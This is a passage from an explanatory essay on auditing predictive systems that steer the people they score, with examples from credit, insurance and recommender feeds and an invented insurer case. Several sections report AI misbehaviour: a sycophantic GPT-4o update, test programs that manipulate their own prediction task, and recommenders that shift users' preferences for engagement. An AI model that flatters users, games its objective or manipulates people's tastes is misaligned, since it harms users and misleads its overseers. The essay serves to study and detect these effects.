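4. Ask whether the rewarded conduct does any good, whether everyone can comply, and who may contest the standard.
5. Choose a remedy.
6. Repeat the review when the system, the stakes or the uses change.

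### Writing down what the system rewards

A large company may run hundreds of models and can't examine them all this closely. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, offer a way to choose which ones to examine. They rate a model low, medium or high on how strongly its predictions change the data it later learns from, and on how serious the consequences of that change are. Credit scoring is high on both. Personal music recommendations are medium on the first and low on the second.

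The second scale covers only the consequences of the model's influence. A hurricane forecast can save thousands of lives, but it rates low because it doesn't affect the hurricane. Fybish and Susnjak acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, so a company could rate its own model too leniently. The scheme is a rough sorting tool, but it needs no data and takes an afternoon.

For the models that matter, the reviewer should write down the company's other objectives as well as the formula. The software can be built to improve one number while managers use a second to decide on a launch and a third to set an employee's bonus. OpenAI's principles discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but managers approved the GPT-4o update because users liked it. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish the metrics they use to judge their product teams, which would expose an objective that isn't in the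 code.

Next, the reviewer lists the ways to improve the score on each proxy, starting with the easiest. To get more comments, a publisher can write something worth discussing or start a fight. To reduce hard braking, a driver can leave more room, drive less, brake too late or leave the phone at home. The reviewer should also ask the people being scored, who will know more tricks than the engineers do.

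### Measuring the change

The right test depends on whether people affect one another. If each person responds mainly to their own score, the company can keep a random group off the new system from the start. If publishers or other users will adapt too, the company needs to launch the system in some regions before others. Outsiders may have to rely on a browser extension.

A reviewer should record what people see separately from what they do. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment on Bluesky in which more diverse feeds reduced people's exposure to toxic content but had only modest effects on their own engagement. William Brady, one of the researchers, concluded that engagement ranking shapes "the informational environment more reliably than it shapes individual actions" over such a period. A company that measured only users' actions could have decided that the ranking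 had little effect.

It is also possible to test for steering before building a model. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and comparing what happens. Suppose a lender labels randomly chosen applicants high-risk and charges them accordingly. If more of them default than in the other group, the label has caused some of the defaults. Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate how many people each group needs:

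N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

a and b are the default rates in the two groups, and 3.84 is the cutoff for a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The lender needs about 1,900 people in each group if the label raises defaults from 10% to 12%, and about 174,000 if it raises them to only 10.2%. At these sizes, the test would still miss the real effect about half the time. Catching it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many people.

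Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the available sample. For a company with few customers, these may include effects that matter greatly to the people affected, so a null result from a small test does not rule out an important effect. The method also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in a similar way. If a label discouraged some borrowers and motivated an equal number of others, the two groups being compared would have the same default rate and the test would find no effect.

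Random labels can also do harm, since some reliable borrowers would be labeled risky by chance and pay more. A lender could limit this by randomizing only applicants close to its usual cutoff, though it would then learn only about those applicants. TikTok withheld protection from a holdout group. To avoid this, Moehring and colleagues would let platforms give the group any change that is meant to prevent immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts, and doesn't increase engagement or revenue.

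### Judging the change

Judging whether a change in people is good is harder than finding out that they have changed. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) separates four things that people tend to confuse: what a person can do, what passes the test, what the evaluator wants, and what society values. The evaluator may want something that society doesn't value, so a person who fools the test isn't always the one at fault.

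Their example is a law graduate who takes golf lessons because elite firms hire people who "fit". On the usual view, she is gaming the interview by faking a trait the firm wants. But if golf matters only because it is associated with being white, male and well-off, the firm's criterion is at fault.

The same four questions sort the conduct in the earlier cases.

| Conduct | Can people do it? | Does it improve the result? | Does the company want it? | Does it benefit the person or others? |
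|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a card bill on time | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paying to join a stranger's card account | If they can afford it | Yes | No | No |
| Going without heating to pay a card bill | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it only wants repayment | No |
| Leaving more room on the road | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not driving home at 2 a.m. | Not if they work nights | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
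| Attacking political opponents in posts | Yes | Yes, on Facebook in 2018 | Apparently not | Rarely |

Companies already look for cases like the bought card account, because these cost them money. They have little reason to look for cases like the unheated home, where the customer is doing what the score rewards and the lender gets paid. A review is therefore most likely to add to what the company already knows by checking for this second kind of case.

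A review should check separately for each group whether its members can comply. Because an accuracy target can discourage good conduct in some groups, Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification algorithms and social outcomes*, propose testing for "aligned incentives", meaning that a system gives people in different groups similar reasons to behave well. For a driving score, a reviewer could compare how much a day worker and a night worker would each save by driving more carefully. Similar savings wouldn't show that both workers can comply, because one of them may be unable to respond to the incentive.

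Contesting a score can mean disputing a fact, such as a trip someone else drove, or disputing the standard, such as the charge for driving at night. Companies usually have a procedure for disputing facts. For disputes about the standard, the reviewer should find out who has the authority to change it and whether a group such as delivery drivers can submit evidence to them. If nobody outside the company can, the reviewer should include that in the findings.

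### Choosing a remedy

If the system rewards the wrong conduct, the company should change the objective. Fybish and Susnjak suggest designing credit models to support borrowers' financial health instead of only predicting default. But someone then has to define financial health, and a lender's definition may include borrowing.

If the objective is sound but some people can't comply with one part of it, dropping the input behind that part is simpler. The reviewer must then check that the remaining inputs don't reveal the same information. A model that isn't given the time of day may still detect night driving from steady speeds on empty roads.

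Capping the stakes helps when a score is useful but has too much influence over people's lives. A smaller surcharge gives drivers less reason to game the score, and in Penn's example, with lower stakes the designer no longer gained from discouraging good conduct. But a cap also weakens the incentive to drive well, so it is a poor choice where the score's good effects are large.

An opt-out, such as an unmonitored insurance policy or an unranked feed, protects people who can't or won't comply, but only if it is a real alternative at a comparable price. It doesn't help third parties.

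Whatever the remedy, one review isn't enough, because people keep learning what a score rewards, and Slee's argument implies that a pilot will look better than the full launch. A new input, a higher surcharge or a new use for an old score should trigger another review.

### An invented insurer

The insurer in this example, its drivers and all the figures are invented.

An insurer uses a phone app to score 100,000 customers. It shows all of them their scores but uses the scores to set prices for only 50,000, chosen at random. After a year, the customers whose scores affect their price brake hard 20% less often than the others and take 25% fewer trips at night. This group includes 3,000 night-shift workers. They also brake more gently, but they still have to commute at night, and they pay $180 more a year than night-shift workers in the other group.

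The insurer's objective is lower claims costs, and hard braking and night trips are two of its proxies. The reviewers can't count either change as a success yet, since drivers might be braking too late or leaving their phones at home. They find 46 claims per 1,000 drivers in the priced half and 50 per 1,000 in the other. Detecting that gap takes about 22,000 drivers in each group under Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula, so 50,000 is enough. The reviewers also count the drivers who left the insurer during the year, because the priced half would seem to improve if its worst drivers left.

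Everyone in the test knows that the app is recording them, so the gap shows the effect of the price alone. Jin and Vasserman couldn't isolate that effect with real customers.

The claims data don't show which part of the score prevented claims. If the night charge prevented 1 of the 4 claims per 1,000, the insurer would need about 340,000 drivers in each group to detect the effect. It doesn't have that many customers, so the reviewers have to decide without this evidence.

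They keep hard braking as a factor in the price because almost anyone, including the night-shift workers, can leave more room, and doing so benefits other people on the road. They remove the night charge because it costs the most for people who can't avoid driving at night. The drivers who did respond to it gave up evening trips, and the insurer's records don't show how much those trips mattered to them.

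If night driving really is riskier, this decision means someone else has to pay for the extra claims. The night-shift workers' surcharges came to $540,000, and recovering that from the other 47,000 priced drivers would cost each of them about $11.50 a year. Reviewers who cared more about charging each driver for their own risk might instead cap the surcharge at, for example, $50. Both groups of reviewers would have the same experimental results, which don't settle which choice is right.

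In the second year, the insurer runs the comparison again without the night charge. If the rest of the score still prevents 3 claims per 1,000, the two halves are large enough to give a better than even chance of detecting it. The reviewers also check whether night-shift workers still pay more than day workers who drive equally carefully. If they do, another input is probably a proxy for the one the insurer dropped.

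### What researchers have proposed and tried

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the broadest proposal, which is to make performativity a main criterion for judging predictive systems, alongside accuracy and computational efficiency. A developer would then report how much a model changes people as well as how well it predicts them. Researchers have checked individual systems for such effects. One group tested whether Wisconsin's early-warning system for high school dropouts changed the outcomes it predicted, as it should if teachers use the warnings to keep students in school.

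Reporting a model's influence on outcomes is safer than building it into the model's target. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* warns that making this influence part of the goal of accuracy often leads to bad outcomes. For example, if a hospital predicts that a patient will die and therefore withdraws treatment, the withdrawal can make the prediction come true.

A narrower approach tests whether the software would exploit its influence if it could. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes small "unit tests" for this. In one, a program has to predict two random numbers that average zero, so zero is the best prediction for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varies less in the next round and becomes easier to predict, so a program that keeps making this worse prediction is manipulating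 its own task.

Ordinarily trained programs passed the test, but many failed once the researchers added an outer layer that repeatedly replaced the weakest competing programs with copies of the strongest. The outer layer judged results over a longer period, so it favored programs that had made their own work easier. Companies that keep whichever version of a product has the best figures run a similar risk.

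Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the programs around so that none stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it had caused. This fix worked in the unit tests but not in a simulated news recommender. The unit tests therefore seem useful as a warning, but passing them, or fixing a failure, is little evidence of how a program would behave in a real feed.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, want designers to forecast, before launching a new recommender, how it would change users' tastes. Their method trains a model on past clicks, uses it to simulate users under the new system, and compares the simulated shifts with a baseline they call natural shifts, which is how tastes would drift if recommendations were random. Designers can then flag or penalize a system that pushes people far from the baseline.

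In a simulation, a recommender that aimed for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on this measure than one that aimed for immediate clicks. The click-focused recommender scored 40% worse than one with the penalty, which still kept users engaged. Carroll and colleagues admit that the method will penalize some harmless systems, since not every unusual change in taste is bad. The method is also hard to apply in practice, because the clicks come from people whom earlier recommenders have already influenced, and nobody observes their tastes directly.

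The choice of baseline can change a review's conclusion. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that a model should be compared with what the organization does now, because nobody can observe a world without the model once it is running. By that standard, a company that already steers people heavily would look good if its next model steered them slightly less. Comparing the model with random recommendations avoids this problem, but no platform would offer them.

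Long-term holdouts are closest to ordinary practice. Moehring and colleagues would require platforms to start a new holdout group every year and freeze its version of the product for at least 12 months. The platform would compare the holdout group's satisfaction, well-being and likelihood of staying with those of other users, and publish the results. It would include extra people from groups at greater risk, such as minors and the heaviest 1% of users, because an average can hide their results.

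The period is long because a change can look like a failure at first. If a calmer feed reduces daily use in the first month but makes people more satisfied after a year, a company that tests for two weeks will reject it. But an annual holdout can't show whether the existing feed was already harmful, because both groups begin with it.

| Proposal | What it tests | Where researchers or companies have tried it |
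|---|---|---|
| Performativity as a standard criterion (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner) | How much a system changes people | Individual systems, including search and dropout warnings |
| Random predictions (Gower-Winter and Krempl) | Whether predictions alter outcomes | Simulated effects and an existing recommendation dataset |
| Unit tests (Krueger and colleagues) | Whether a program exploits its influence | Toy environments |
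| Forecasts of changing tastes (Carroll and colleagues) | Whether a recommender shifts preferences | Simulated users |
| Public, audited 12-month holdouts (Moehring and colleagues) | What a year of changes does to users | Companies run private holdouts; the public version appears to be only a proposal |

Meta and Twitter have voluntarily published results from holdouts that lasted years. Meta withheld advertisements from some users, and Twitter withheld the personalized feed. These cases show that platforms can run such tests and withstand publishing the results, but not that they would publish embarrassing ones.

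### Objections to reviewing objectives

A company will object that explaining a score helps people game it. This is a serious problem for fraud detection, because fraudsters have the most interest in learning the rules. The objection is weaker for a driving score, because the insurer wants customers to change how they drive in response. The risk also depends on how much the company discloses. Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms publish every signal in a ranking formula, but only which quarter of the range its weight falls in. A publisher would learn that comments count heavily, but not that one comment is worth 30 likes. An auditor could see the exact weights.

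Companies can game disclosure too. A platform that measures viewing time in seconds instead of minutes can make the disclosed weight 60 times smaller without changing the ranking of posts. Moehring and colleagues would prevent this by multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its signal, so the choice of unit cancels out.

Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones. A big platform may run thousands of experiments a year, so keeping one group aside for longer adds little work. A small lender may never have enough customers to detect anything but a large effect. It could still do the parts of a review that need no experiment, such as listing the easiest ways to raise a score, or it could pool its data with other lenders.

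Some steering is also welcome. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, its predictions will keep turning out wrong, because the drivers brake. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* mentions software that estimates which police officers are at risk of misconduct or other serious incidents, so that supervisors can step in. Both systems are meant to change behavior. A review that treated all influence as a fault would condemn good systems along with bad ones, so the question about real benefit has to come before the choice of remedy.

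The most difficult objection is that reviewers would impose their own standards, and they would. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues that whose desired effects count is a political question. Someone has to decide whether a night-shift worker's $180 matters more than $11.50 for everybody else, and an auditor has no special authority to do so. But leaving the objective alone doesn't avoid the choice, because the company has already made it. It is reasonable to ask reviewers to keep their measurements separate from their verdict and publish both, so that people who reject the verdict can still use the facts.

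### Who should do the reviewing

A company's own staff are the best placed to measure steering because they can change the system, see all the data and start a test the same day. They also have knowledge that is hard to pass on. In *Seeing like a newsfeed*, Munger describes how much work it took, in the academics' experiments with Meta, to turn an idea such as "content from like-minded sources" into something the feed's software could measure. He argues that much of this know-how is tacit and of little use to anyone outside the company.

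But internal teams can't be the only reviewers, because their managers can overrule them, as happened to Facebook's researchers and OpenAI's testers.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues distinguish three obstacles for outsiders, who can't easily change a closed platform, observe what happens on it, or find out how it works. An auditor with a contract can overcome some of these obstacles and can compare several companies. But the company being audited usually pays the auditor and decides what to hand over.

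An auditor also needs to inspect the experiment itself. Moehring and colleagues point out that a platform could neglect its holdout group, for instance by not retraining the models that choose posts for that group. The holdout group's feed would then get steadily worse, making the main feed seem to improve by comparison. They therefore propose that an independent auditor examine both systems every year, along with how the platform chose the people in each group.

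Regulators can demand documents and order changes, which neither of the others can do. But they can act only within the law and may need more staff, as California's Department of Insurance said of Assembly Bill 311.

Dividing the job would probably work best. The company's staff would run the tests, because nobody else can run them as well. An independent auditor would check the groups and calculations and look for anything the company left out, and the company shouldn't be free to replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. The regulator would decide which questions every review must answer and would hear complaints from people who can't comply.

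How much further a regulator should go depends on the product. For car insurance, an official who already approves rates could reasonably prohibit an input such as night driving. For a social media feed, it would be safer to require the company to publish how its ranking affects users and publishers, and to issue orders only to address specific harms, such as harm to children, than to let an official choose what the feed rewards.
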